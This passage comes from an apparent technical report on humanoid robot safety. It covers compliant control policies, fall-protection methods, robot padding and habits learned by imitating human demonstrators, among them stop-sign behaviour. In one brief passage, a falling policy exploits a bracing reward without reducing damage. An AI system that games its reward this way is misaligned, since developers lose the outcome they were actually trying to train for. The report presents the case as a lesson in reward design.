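$$F = \frac{K_p\,\Delta\theta}{L} = \frac{40 \times 0.3}{0.4} = 30 \text{ N}$$

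This force is about the weight of a 3 kg object, and it lasts as long as the arm is blocked and the target does not move.

However, the policy can move the target, and Liao and colleagues deliberately allow the target to go beyond the joint's limits. If the policy responds to the error by moving the target another 0.3 radians ahead, the force doubles to 60 newtons. Only the motor's torque limit stops the force from rising further. With an assumed limit of 30 newton-metres, the hand could press with 75 newtons.

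A measurement by Margolis and colleagues suggests that this happens. They pulled on the hands of a simulated G1 standing under a conventional tracking policy and divided the force by the distance the hand moved. They got about 550 newtons per metre, which would give 66 newtons at 12 cm. The assumed shoulder spring gives less than half that. The arm itself was probably stiffer still, because the robot tended to shuffle its feet when pulled and the test counted that movement as yielding.

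A steady 66 newtons is just above the 65-newton limit for the face in the ISO specification and about half of the 140-newton limit for the chest. An arm that keeps pressing is therefore unlikely to injure a healthy adult's chest, but it can hurt a face or pin someone against a wall. Legs press harder. The G1's knee gain is about 99 newton-metres per radian, so a shin blocked 0.3 radians short of its target presses with 99 newtons at a point 30 cm below the knee, even before the policy moves the target. That is close to the 110-newton limit for the abdomen.

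Margolis and colleagues kept the joint gains fixed and, through their choice of reward, trained single policies whose hands could be as soft as 40 newtons per metre or as stiff as 1,000.

SONIC's emergency stop removes the push by setting $K_p$ to zero and keeping only the damping. The 30 newtons in the example would disappear, but nothing would then hold the robot up. One of the stop's automatic triggers is a joint that moves too fast, which a blocked arm wouldn't set off because it is hardly moving.

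### Teaching a policy how far to give way

SoftMimic, a method from Margolis and colleagues, keeps the tracking reward but changes the motion the policy has to match. Before training, software generates many variations of a clip, each showing how the robot should move if something pushes on one of its hands.

To make a variation, the software picks a hand, a moment in the clip and a stiffness $K$ between 40 and 1,000 newtons per metre. It then picks a distance for the hand to move and multiplies it by the stiffness to get the force, which may not exceed 140 newtons. The hand's new target is

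$$p_{des} = p_{ref} + \frac{F}{K}$$

so a force of 20 newtons moves the hand by 20 cm at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, but by only 2 cm at 1,000. Some variations imitate collisions instead, by placing a virtual obstacle in the hand's path. These are more likely at moments when the hand is moving fast, since a fast hand sweeps through more space and has more chances to hit something.

Moving the hand alone could pull the robot off balance, so an inverse kinematics solver computes a pose for the whole body. The solver gives highest priority to the hand's new target, then to keeping the feet in place, then to balance, and last to the style of the original movement. If the hand or a standing foot ends up more than 5 cm from its target, the software reduces the force by a fifth and tries again. It turns one minute of motion into 40 minutes of variations in about a minute of computing.

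During reinforcement learning, the simulator applies the chosen force. The policy receives the original reference, the stiffness command and a short history of its joint readings and actions, but not the force or the adjusted motion. The reward depends on matching the adjusted motion and pressing back with the right force, so the policy has to infer the push from its joints and respond as a spring of the commanded stiffness would. The range of stiffness reflects how well it can do this. A separate force estimator was off by about 4 newtons on average, which corresponds to an error of 10 cm at a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre.

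The team trained a separate policy for each of six clips and compared them with stiff policies that had experienced the same forces but were rewarded for following the original clip. In simulation, the robot raised its arms beside a wall, bumped a table with its hand while walking, and hit the top of a misplaced box. At low stiffness, SoftMimic's peak forces were clearly lower in all three tests, and the paper summarizes the improvement as "nearly half the force" of the baseline. When the robot's hand ran into a tower of blocks, it nudged the tower at a low stiffness setting but knocked it over at a high one. A physical G1, using a policy trained on a single clip of someone lifting a 20 cm box, also picked up wider boxes without crushing them.

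The cost appears when nothing touches the robot:

| Clip | Joint error, SoftMimic | Joint error, stiff policy | Position error, SoftMimic | Position error, stiff policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6.39° | 6.09° | 3.44 cm | 3.50 cm |
| Lifting a box | 5.04° | 2.04° | 2.65 cm | 1.36 cm |
| Dancing | 11.10° | 5.16° | 6.05 cm | 3.01 cm |

Margolis and colleagues call the increase minor. That is true for walking, but the position error roughly doubled for the other two clips, including dancing, which is the closest of the three to a kick. An extra 3 cm would hardly matter to an audience watching a dance, but it slightly widens the space the robot needs around it.

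### Capping the push

A spring's force grows as it stretches, so even a soft spring can press hard if the robot is far from its reference. GentleHumanoid, a method by Lu and colleagues, caps this force at a limit the user can change. It covers the shoulders, elbows and hands, and models each as a small virtual mass with two springs attached.

The driving spring pulls the body part toward the reference motion:

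$$f_{drive} = K_p(x_{tar} - x) + K_d(v_{tar} - v)$$

where $x$ and $v$ are its position and velocity, and $x_{tar}$ and $v_{tar}$ are the values in the reference. The interaction spring stands in for a person or an object. Its far end can stay at the point of first contact, as if the robot were pressing on something, or move to a position taken from another human pose, as if somebody were guiding the arm. Taking all the positions from one recorded pose keeps the forces on the shoulder, elbow and hand consistent with each other.

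The cap, $\tau_{safe}$, applies to the driving spring:

$$f_{limited} = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau_{safe}}{\lVert f_{drive}\rVert}\right) f_{drive}$$

During training the cap varies between 5 and 15 newtons, and the policy receives the current value as an input, so an operator can set the cap later without retraining. The stiffness is $\tau_{safe}$ divided by 5 cm, so a stationary arm reaches its full force when it is 5 cm from the reference and presses no harder beyond that. The policy earns reward for moving as the virtual masses would and for producing the matching forces, and it loses reward if the force exceeds the cap by more than 10 newtons.

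The next table compares the force each policy exerts on a person who holds the robot's hand away from the reference. The forces are calculated as if the compliant policies behave exactly as designed and the stiff policy keeps its measured stiffness.

| Policy | Hand held 5 cm away | Hand held 12 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tracking, 550 N/m | 28 N | 66 N |
| SoftMimic set to 1,000 N/m | 50 N | 120 N |
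| SoftMimic set to 40 N/m | 2 N | 5 N |
| GentleHumanoid capped at 10 N | 10 N | 10 N |

At its stiffest setting, SoftMimic presses harder than the conventional policy, so the user has to choose the stiffness well. Margolis and colleagues leave the choice of stiffness for each task to future work. They expect robots to need to change it as they go, using high stiffness to lift a heavy box and low stiffness to hand something to a person.

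On the physical G1, with GentleHumanoid's force cap set to 10 newtons, the arm gave way at about that force in several postures, compared with peaks of 24.59 and 51.14 newtons for the two conventional policies. In the simulated hug, the hand also settled at about 10 newtons. The physical robot then hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure pads, sometimes deliberately out of position. The forces stayed bounded with GentleHumanoid but were higher and less predictable with the other policies. With the cap at 5 newtons, the robot held a balloon. Under the conventional policies, the robot squeezed the balloon until it lost its balance and dropped it.

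Lu and colleagues also show the robot shaking hands with the cap set to 5 newtons, so that its hand moves along with the person's. They don't report the force during the handshake, but elsewhere the real robot sometimes exceeded its cap by 1 to 3 newtons. At this setting, that would be up to 60% over the cap but still a light touch. Even 15 newtons concentrated on a quarter of a square centimetre produces half the pressure that the ISO specification allows on the chest. The paper does not report how accurately the policy follows a reference in free space, so its loss of tracking accuracy cannot be compared with SoftMimic's.

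### Dropping the reference during a pull

Li and colleagues avoid constructing compliant movements altogether. In CompliantBot's training, a virtual spring takes hold of a randomly chosen part of the robot, which may be on the torso, an arm or a leg, and pulls it toward a fixed point. The robot can reduce the force by moving toward that point. While the spring is pulling, the reward becomes

$$r = w_m\,r_{track} + 2\,w_c\,r_{force} + r_{reg}, \qquad w_m = 1 - w_c$$

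The force term $r_{force}$ rises as the pull approaches a chosen target, and $r_{reg}$ contains the usual terms for smooth, stable movement. The weight $w_c$ increases as the target decreases. With a target of zero, $w_c$ is 1 and $w_m$ is 0, so the tracking reward disappears during the pull. It returns in full when the spring is released, so the policy is rewarded for resuming the movement.

The team compared CompliantBot with the two stiff policies described earlier and with published versions of SoftMimic and GentleHumanoid. The first column gives the distance moved under the steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons. The second gives the average force under the pull of a spring with a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre.

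| Policy | Distance yielded | Force from spring | Trials completed (steady pulls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking reward only | 9.96 cm | 7.04 N | 97.5% |
| Tracking reward, trained with pulls | 6.80 cm | 7.06 N | 97.3% |
| GentleHumanoid | 13.42 cm | 6.89 N | 95.3% |
| SoftMimic | 21.69 cm | 6.95 N | 90.9% |
| CompliantBot | 18.75 cm | 6.56 N | 99.8% |

CompliantBot moved nearly three times as far as a policy trained with the same forces but an unchanged reward, which is good evidence that the reward makes the difference. Force fell by only about 7%, though it fell further in a separate test on a walking robot with a spring attached to its wrist, from an average of 13.5 newtons to 10.3. The comparison with the two older methods favours CompliantBot because the test pulls acted all over the body, whereas SoftMimic was trained with forces only on the hands and GentleHumanoid with forces only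 on the upper body.

Yielding can also keep the robot from falling, which is better for anyone standing next to it. In one simulated dance, a spring pulled at the robot's wrist. The stiff policy resisted until the force grew too large and the robot fell. CompliantBot moved with the pull and stayed up.

The physical robot yielded with its whole body, raising its arm toward a light pull on the wrist and stepping sideways with a stronger one. Yielding is comfortable for the person pulling, but the robot might step onto somebody else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policy has no information about its surroundings and can't determine which contacts to resist or where it is safe to move.

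### Gentle tests and fast limbs

GentleHumanoid caps how hard the motors push, but it doesn't slow the hand before contact. A hand with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 2 m/s carries 4 joules of kinetic energy. A force of 10 newtons would need 40 cm to absorb that energy, but a person's chest has to absorb it within a few centimetres, which takes a much larger force. The first peak in force also comes too soon for the policy to prevent it. Compliance helps mainly after that peak, when a stiff robot would keep pressing.

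The training conditions are also very different from a blow. SoftMimic's gradual pushes build up at 0.1 to 1 m/s, compared with 5 m/s for the kick in the previous section. The virtual objects in its training have a stiffness of at most 1,000 newtons per metre, and the interaction springs in GentleHumanoid reach 250. The ISO specification lists 10,000 for the abdomen and 25,000 for the chest. SoftMimic reduced the force against a simulated wall, which is stiffer than the chest or abdomen, but the robot was raising its arms rather than punching.

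None of the three papers measures a robot's kick hitting anything. Lu and colleagues removed some highly dynamic movements from their data because they didn't suit close interaction with people. CompliantBot's tests include the knees and ankles, but only with someone pulling on the leg. SONIC's tracking policy, by contrast, was trained on 317,189 clips, of which 50,162 show combat, and its reward has no term for compliance.

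Developers may be able to add compliance to policies like SONIC's without retraining them. *ILA* (2026) describes an adapter that changes the reference but not the tracking policy, and tests it on trackers including SONIC. In those tests, an external force guides one of the robot's hands toward a new position while the rest of the body continues its movement. *Compliant GMT* (2026) also adjusts the reference. It makes the whole body compliant during highly dynamic movements, whereas earlier general-purpose trackers limited compliance to the upper body.

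A kick makes yielding harder because the robot is standing on one leg. SoftMimic's solver keeps the standing feet in place while the rest of the body yields, and Margolis and colleagues note that this may be too restrictive when the robot needs to take a step. A robot that yields when its foot hits someone may have to put that foot down quickly to avoid falling, and the closest place to step may be where the person is standing.

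## Falling and regaining balance

People react to a stumble before they have time to think, and engineers have often copied these reactions to help robots stay upright or fall without breaking. The reactions suit a soft body that heals, but a metal robot that repeats them can break its own joints or hit someone nearby.

### What people do when they stumble

A person who trips often throws out their arms. Swinging the arms one way turns the trunk the other way, which gives the person time for a quick step that puts a foot back under their weight. Both reactions can also keep a rigid robot upright, so the danger is mainly to people nearby. The robot's arms sweep through space it did not need a moment earlier, and its foot has to land where it will restore balance, even if someone is standing there.

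*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and classed 15 as strikes by an arm or the trunk and 10 as contact with a swinging leg. In a typical arm strike, the robot moved its arm fast and rapidly corrected its trunk while a person was too close. The events came from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos, so the counts do not give an accident rate.

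Most robot safety standards require that stopping the machine create no new hazards. A moving humanoid may need to recoil or shift its limbs before it can stand still. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for an IEEE study group, Prather and Keller (2025) warn that these movements could add hazards even when they prevent a fall. They also note that no standard test exists for balance as a safety function.

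A person who can't regain balance puts out their hands, lets the knees or hips take part of the blow and keeps the head off the ground. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) point out in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robot has no soft tissue to absorb the impact, and that a broken wrist, which heals in a person, puts a robot out of service. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeFall* that the hands of large humanoids also contain delicate mechanisms that can't withstand a fall. It does make sense for a robot to protect its head, which often holds expensive sensors, but a robot that twists to do so may bring a hard elbow or shoulder down on anyone below.

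### Rewarding the brace and rewarding low damage

Shi and colleagues argue that earlier methods for controlled falling either rely on unsuitable human assumptions, such as using the knees or pelvis to soften the landing, or follow fixed trajectories that suit only a few kinds of fall. They had a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing with its arms. The robot pushed its arms out straight against the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints, so the policy earned the reward without reducing the damage.

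They then penalised damage directly and left the policy to find its own way to fall:

| What the policy loses reward for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the root (squared) | 1.03 |
| Contact force on the head, torso and pelvis | 0.02 |
| Contact forces on all parts, with the ankles counted less (squared) | 0.001 |
| Speed of a joint as it runs into its end stop (squared) | 7.25 |
| Joint angles beyond their limits | 29 |
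| Motor torque above 95% of the maximum | 24.65 |
| Torque in general (squared) | 0.0029 |
| Abrupt changes in the commands | 0.0067 |
| Abrupt changes in joint speed (squared) | 0.0002 |

The quantities have different units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a larger penalty. Training used pushes of up to 850 newtons and sometimes disabled a joint. The policy learned to bend the robot's arms into a triangle, which distributes the impact over several joints, and to spread its legs, which lowers the body and stops it from rolling.

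The team tested the policy on a simulated G1 in 162 combinations of conditions, with about 100 repeats of each:

| Start | Cause of the fall | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Push of 350, 550 or 750 N to the head, torso or pelvis, from eight directions | 72 |
| Walking at 0.15, 0.4 or 0.75 m/s | Push of 750 N to the same parts, from the same directions | 72 |
| Walking at the same speeds | One of six joints in the left leg loses all its torque | 18 |

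The new policy was compared with three alternatives: an ordinary standing and walking policy, motors producing no torque, and motors holding the robot's starting pose. The tests measured contact force, the kinetic energy of each body part, and how hard the joints hit their end stops. Letting the robot go limp with no torque was worst on all three measures. The ordinary policy did worse than holding a pose on contact force and joint impacts, even though it was controlling the joints to keep the robot up. The new policy had the lowest contact force and kinetic energy, but its joints hit their stops slightly harder than when the robot held its pose, probably because it used them to brace.

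Kinetic energy is the most relevant of these measures for a bystander, and the new policy reduced it overall. However, a larger share of the remaining energy was in the shoulders and elbows than when the robot held a pose, and its spread legs covered more of the floor.

These comparisons don't settle the argument about human assumptions, because none of the three alternatives was a human-inspired falling method. The learned triangle also looks rather like a person landing on their forearms. The failed reward supports the argument better, since it specified a human reaction and produced a harmful version of it. In a physical test, a researcher pushed a G1 as it walked, and the team switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The robot braced as it had in simulation, but the paper reports no force measurements for the physical falls.

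### What SafeFall measures

A robot outside the laboratory has to detect a fall itself. Meng and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this from the robot's tilt, rotation and joint readings, using 81,920 simulated walks in which slips, trips, delays and other faults upset the robot's balance. One version predicted falls an average of 0.41 seconds before impact and misclassified 0.06% of stable states as falls. When the network predicts a fall, a second policy takes over from the walking controller to limit the damage.

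The team tested this second policy in more than 5,000 simulated falls, with starting speeds of up to 4 m/s. The table gives the peak loads, averaged over the falls. Joint torque is the twisting load on a joint, joint reaction force is the load between the two parts the joint connects, and contact force is the load between the robot and the ground.

| Response to the fall | Joint torque | Joint reaction force | Contact force | Collisions on protected parts |
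|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the normal policy | 613 N·m | 4,096 N | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold the default pose | 402 N·m | 3,064 N | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damp the joints only | 304 N·m | 2,844 N | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 132 N·m | 1,361 N | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

Compared with continuing the normal policy, SafeFall reduced joint torque by 78.4%, joint reaction force by 66.8% and contact force by 68.3%. But the normal policy did worst on every measure, again doing worse than holding a pose. Compared with joint damping, SafeFall's reductions were still large, at about 57%, 52% and 59% respectively.

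On a physical G1, the team used motion capture to estimate the peak impulse (force added up over time) in a 100-millisecond window. SafeFall reduced it by 22.1%, from 367.1 newton-seconds with damping to 286.1. The team did not measure the three headline quantities on the real robot. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it offers little protection on stairs.

SafeFall is designed to protect the robot, and its reward penalises a hit on the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as an equally hard hit on the torso, thighs or elbows. The robot therefore flips its hands upward and lands on its elbows, or turns so that its torso takes the impact. It sometimes rotates its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do. If a child were lying underneath, an elbow would be one of the most harmful parts of the robot to hit them, but the policy has no camera and its reward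 does not distinguish a child from the floor.

### Padding the robot

Padding could protect both a robot and whatever it hits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid, the PM01, with a material that is soft when pressed slowly and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight onto samples from one metre, a 12 mm layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The robot suffered serious damage after one or two dynamic falls without padding, but still worked after more than 30 falls with it.

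The team also measured what the robot did to its surroundings, which the other two falling studies did not. When they pushed the robot over onto pressure-sensitive film, the peak pressure on the floor was 122.8 megapascals without padding and 71.6 with it. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag at a fixed speed, padding reduced the peak from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The padded arm's peak is still more than six times the pressure that the ISO contact specification allows in sustained contact with an adult's chest. A punching bag is only a rough substitute for a person, but this test is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm to people.

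Wang and colleagues also trained a falling policy, but they found that copying people helped. Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable solution. It worked better when they recorded experts falling safely, retargeted the movements to the robot and rewarded it for imitating them. The padding may help explain why their approach differs from Shi and colleagues'. A robot with thick knee pads can land on its knees as a person might, while a bare metal robot may break them. Whether to use a human falling technique therefore depends on how soft the robot is. Both teams trained their robots mainly to protect the machine.

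### The H1 that thrashed on its tether

In a video that spread in May 2025, a humanoid attached to a stand suddenly flails its arms and legs, coming close to two people working on it. This looks like a balance reaction going badly wrong. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* identified the robot as probably a Unitree H1, which is 1.8 m tall, weighs 47 kg and can produce 360 newton-metres of torque at a joint.

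The cause remains unconfirmed. A YouTube channel suggested that the tether at the robot's head disturbed its sense of balance, so it responded as if it were falling. New Atlas also suggested that the handlers might have run a program that did not work as expected, but had no confirmation of either theory from Unitree. heise's *Malfunction* attributed the incident to a probable coding error but gave no evidence.

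A different video has a better explanation. In July 2025, an H1 belonging to the robot-fighting company REK thrashed while hanging from a crane and brought the apparatus down. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, quotes REK's Cix Liv as saying the team "ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". The clip had not been independently verified, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Fox News appears to have confused the two incidents, placing Liv's robot in a factory in China, the setting usually given for the May video.

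Liv's explanation is mechanically plausible. A policy trained with the robot on the ground has learned that moving a leg changes the robot's tilt. If the robot is hanging, the same movement may not correct the tilt, and the policy can keep issuing large commands because the error remains. This could also have happened in May, but the July explanation is not evidence that it did. Neither video clearly shows an inherited hazard, since a policy can learn such corrections in simulation without human data.

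### When a humanoid falls on someone

No published study appears to have measured the injuries from a humanoid falling onto a person, or even onto a crash-test dummy. "Fall onto human" was the largest category in Wen's collection, with 18 of the 126 events, but Wen studied it further only in simulation. The risk estimate depends on how many warning signs the robot has shown:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-cq}}{1+e^{-a(m-b)}}$$

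Here $m$ is the number of different signs and $q$ is how often signs have occurred recently. With $a=1.6$, $b=2$ and $c=1.2$, a slipping foot gives a probability of 0.12. A sudden trunk rotation raises it to 0.46, and a sideways shift of the centre of mass raises it to 0.81. Wen set the parameters to demonstrate the method, so 0.81 is not an observed accident rate. At 0.81, the simulated robot stops stepping, stiffens its feet and extends its arms to regain balance. It avoids the fall, but on a real robot the extended arms could hit the person the system is meant to protect.

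A simple calculation suggests how fast the robot would be moving. If a stiff robot of height $L$ topples about its feet like a uniform rod, the speed of its head when it has dropped to height $h$ is

$$v = \sqrt{3g(L-h)}$$

If a 1.8 m robot fell over, its head would be moving at about 4.2 m/s when it reached the height of a 1.2 m child and 7.3 m/s when it hit the floor. Bending the knees or landing on the arms would change these speeds. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, a service robot hit dummies at 3.1 m/s, and the estimated risk of serious injury to the child was 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. Those percentages don't apply to a falling humanoid, which has a different shape and strikes from above, but the same kind of dummy could be used to test one.

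The nearest real case is the collision in Chengdu that injured an elderly spectator. According to Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, the spectator and the robot both fell in a shopping mall on 3 February 2026. Witnesses said the spectator had been trying to avoid the robot. The account does not establish whether the robot landed on the spectator or which impact caused the injury.

A fallen robot can also trap someone. Prather and Keller give the average weight of a humanoid as 66 kg and warn that one could pin a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. Padding would spread the load but would not make the robot lighter.

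The roboticist Rodney Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. In the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the robot's motors put a lot of energy into the legs to correct a stumble, and that if the correction fails, the legs can swing freely and hit someone hard. Brooks gives no injury measurements, but recalls being much too close to Agility's Digit robot when it fell.

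Brooks also warns against judging large robots by small ones, estimating that a robot twice the size needs at least eight times the energy. An exact copy at twice the size would release 16 times as much energy in a fall, because it would weigh eight times as much and fall twice as far. But the H1 is light for its height, so it releases only about 1.9 times as much energy when it topples as the 35 kg G1 does. The 3-metre rule leaves 1.2 metres beyond the H1's height for stumbling steps and outstretched arms. This margin seems sensible, but nobody has tested it.

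A robot cannot keep that distance while helping someone out of bed. It could instead get lower when people approach. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a new Agility humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The benefit is mechanical, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall and covers less ground if it topples. It still has to detect the person early enough to kneel before they come within reach.

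## Habits copied from teleoperators, filmed people and drivers

Robots that learn from teleoperation, video or recorded driving copy the choices people make around each other as well as their movements. These choices include how fast to reach across a table, how hard to grip a cup and whether to look before stepping back.

Some habits are already bad when people have them, such as failing to stop at a stop sign. Others are sound only because a person performs them. A carer can reach quickly past a patient's face because the carer is watching the face and will steer around it. In the collision model used earlier, a robot hand with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits a face at 1 m/s, an ordinary reaching speed, produces a peak force of about 366 newtons, more than five times the 65-newton limit. A human hand with an effective mass of 1 kg would also exceed the limit, at about 247 newtons, so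 the carer's reach is safe mainly because the carer avoids hitting the face.

Developers can deal with the first fault by removing bad examples from the data. This doesn't work for the carer's reach, which was a good example, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove it.

### What behaviour cloning rewards

Behaviour cloning starts from $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, where $s_i$ is what the robot sensed and $a_i$ is what the demonstrator did. Training looks for the policy settings $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

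$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. The formula has no term for the action's consequences, so a recording in which the hand nearly hit a child counts as much as a careful one. The trained policy would also be the same whether skipping a precaution risked a minor injury or a death.

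Suppose demonstrators check behind them before stepping back in only 10% of recordings of the same situation. If the policy checks with probability $p$, its average score is

$$L(p) = 0.1\log p + 0.9\log(1-p)$$

The score is highest where $0.1/p = 0.9/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.1$. A perfect copy therefore skips the check 90% of the time. A policy that checked 90% of the time would score −2.08 instead of −0.33, so training would push it back toward skipping the check.

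The robot can also be more careless than the people it copied. If people usually skip a check, a robot that always takes the most probable action, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, will never check. A policy that outputs a single number and is trained on squared error learns the average. If one driver in ten stops at a sign and the other nine roll through at 5 mph, this policy learns to roll through every time at 4.5 mph.

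Collecting more demonstrations only makes the robot copy the 90% rate of skipping the check more accurately. The danger may not show up in the recordings either. If skipping the check hurts someone once in 100,000 times, a set of 1,000 recordings has about a 99% chance of containing no accident. A fleet of robots that stepped back a million times a day would skip the check 900,000 times and hurt about nine people.

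### From a head-mounted camera to robot commands

Teleoperation needs a robot for every recording, so researchers also use video that people film of their own hands while cooking, tidying or working. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, review the ways of turning this footage into robot skills. Some methods only use it to train the part of a policy that interprets images, or to learn how scenes change over time. The most direct methods manufacture robot demonstrations from it:

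1. Software estimates the positions of the hand's joints in each frame. It also has to track the camera, because otherwise a turn of the head looks like a movement of the hand. A method called HaWoR fills in the hand's motion while it is out of view.
2. Some methods also reconstruct the object and the places where the hand touches it.
3. Retargeting converts the hand's path into positions for the robot's arm and fingers.
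4. Software can then edit the video to resemble what the robot's camera will see. A method called Phantom paints out the human arm and draws a robot over the scene.
5. A policy trains on the edited images and the retargeted movements as if a robot had recorded both.

The camera did not record any robot commands, so every action in the finished dataset is an estimate.

| Quantity | How the software gets it | What an error can do |
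|---|---|---|
| Hand position | Estimates it from the image, where depth is ambiguous and objects hide the fingers | The robot stops short of the object or pushes into it |
| Contact | Infers it from how close the hand and object appear to be | The robot grips too early or presses where the person only hovered |
| Grip force | Cannot see it | The robot's controller determines the force instead |
| Friction | Cannot see it, so a simulator has to assume a value | The object slips, or the robot squeezes harder than it needs to |

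Wang and colleagues warn that hidden fingers, ambiguous depth and camera-tracking errors can corrupt the action labels. They also note that a robot moving within its joint limits can still lose contact or slip, because the forces and friction were not observed. The editing step can also alter the object or the contact area, so that the image no longer matches its paired action.

Behaviour cloning treats these estimates as the demonstrator's actual actions. Random errors partly cancel out over many clips, but the policy copies consistent ones. If the software always places the fingertips 1 cm too deep, the policy learns to push 1 cm too deep. One system in the review, ACE-Ego-0, gives less weight to actions it estimates less reliably. That should reduce the influence of bad reconstructions, but a careless action that the software reconstructs accurately keeps its full weight.

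Another approach is to copy the object's motion instead of the hand's. DexMachina trains policies to reproduce the object's movements but lets the robot learn its own way to produce them. This avoids copying a person's hasty reach, but the robot might move its arm closer to somebody's face, since the object's path doesn't determine the arm's.

### How a position error becomes a force

Contact turns small errors in position into forces. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, explain that a robot presses hard when its commanded position lies inside a stiff surface. If the robot's hand and the person's body both behave like springs, the steady force is

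$$F = \delta\,\frac{k_r k_h}{k_r + k_h}$$

where $\delta$ is how far inside the surface the command lies, $k_r$ is the stiffness of the robot at its hand and $k_h$ is the stiffness of the body region. The table gives the force from a 1 cm error, using the body stiffnesses and sustained force limits in the ISO contact specification. The first robot stiffness is the one that Margolis and colleagues measured for a simulated G1 under a conventional tracking policy, and the other two are assumed values for stiffer arms.

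| Robot stiffness at the hand | Force on the face (limit 65 N) | Force on the abdomen (limit 110 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 550 N/m | 5 N | 5 N |
| 10,000 N/m | 88 N | 50 N |
| 50,000 N/m | 300 N | 83 N |

The same error in a video reconstruction is harmless on a soft arm but makes a stiff one exceed the contact limit for the face. Developers therefore need to know which robot and controller will use a video dataset before they can judge whether it is accurate enough.

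Teleoperators create grip force by commanding the fingers to close further than the object allows. Suppose a gripper has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the operator commands a 5 cm opening while it holds a rigid cup 6 cm wide. The gripper squeezes with 10 newtons. If a policy trained on this demonstration repeats the 5 cm command on a rigid 7 cm cup, the squeeze doubles to 20 newtons. An operator would notice a paper cup buckling and ease off, but the policy can learn to do this only if the recordings include such moments and the robot's sensors register the buckling. If the dataset stores the opening the fingers reached instead of the one the operator commanded, the policy will command 6 cm and barely hold the first cup.

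The equipment can also cause bad habits in operators. An operator who feels nothing through the controls has a reason to squeeze harder than necessary, because a little extra force usually won't spoil the recording but dropping a cup will.

Success rates do not measure this kind of fault. SONIC's score for putting an apple on a plate, for example, does not measure how tightly the hand held the apple. The balloon test described earlier found excess force in policies that track reference motions, so it doesn't show how hard a policy cloned from an operator would squeeze. Zhang and colleagues write that data on failures and near misses during contact is scarce, and they call for standard measures of force and of how often robots exceed force limits. A simple test would put force sensors inside the cup, let operators and the trained policy handle it the same number of times, and compare the peak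 forces.

### Adding force and touch

Some researchers record touch as well as movement. In RoboPaint, one of the systems that Wang and colleagues review, people wear gloves while several cameras and touch sensors record what they do. Software then reproduces the movements in simulation. This provides some of what ordinary video lacks, but loses video's main advantage, which is that anyone with a camera can make it.

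Force sensing also helps, according to Zhang and colleagues, because it lets a robot detect when contact begins or an object starts to slip, and slow its approach before the force peaks. They favour policies that specify a desired force or stiffness over ones that command motor torques directly. They say a useful limit covers the size of the force, how fast it rises and how much impulse it delivers. One of their examples is a rule against applying more than 5 newtons to a cable.

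A policy trained on recorded forces still learns to imitate the demonstrators. If they grip too hard, it will copy the hard grip more accurately than a policy that has to infer force from other data.

A force that is safe when a careful person applies it can be unsafe when a robot does, partly because fingertips are soft. A fingertip pressing with 10 newtons over 1 square centimetre produces 10 newtons per square centimetre. A hard edge pressing with the same force on a tenth of that area produces 100, which is close to the 120 that the ISO specification allows on the chest. Wang and colleagues also note that the places where a human hand touches an object may not suit the robot's hand.

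### Human drivers at stop signs

Driving has the longest record of copied habits. Tesla has used recordings of human drivers to train Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person must supervise at all times. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated version 12 in 2023. InsideEVs quoted him as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that".

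Tesla intended its cars to learn only from good driving. *Cars that learn from humans*, an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk posted on an owners' forum, reports that the company had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early that year. Human reviewers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, explained that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

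Stop signs are a hard case for this kind of selection because hardly any drivers come to a full stop. At the demonstration, according to InsideEVs, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy cited company data showing that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. The figure depends on how Tesla defined a stop, since a car creeping at half a mile per hour could count either way. If the figure is right, a system that copied these drivers perfectly would stop at one sign in 200. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

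These remarks are good evidence that a bad habit was common in human driving data and that Tesla had to correct for it. In the same demonstration, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. This is consistent with a copied habit, but the car could also have misjudged the line or its own speed.

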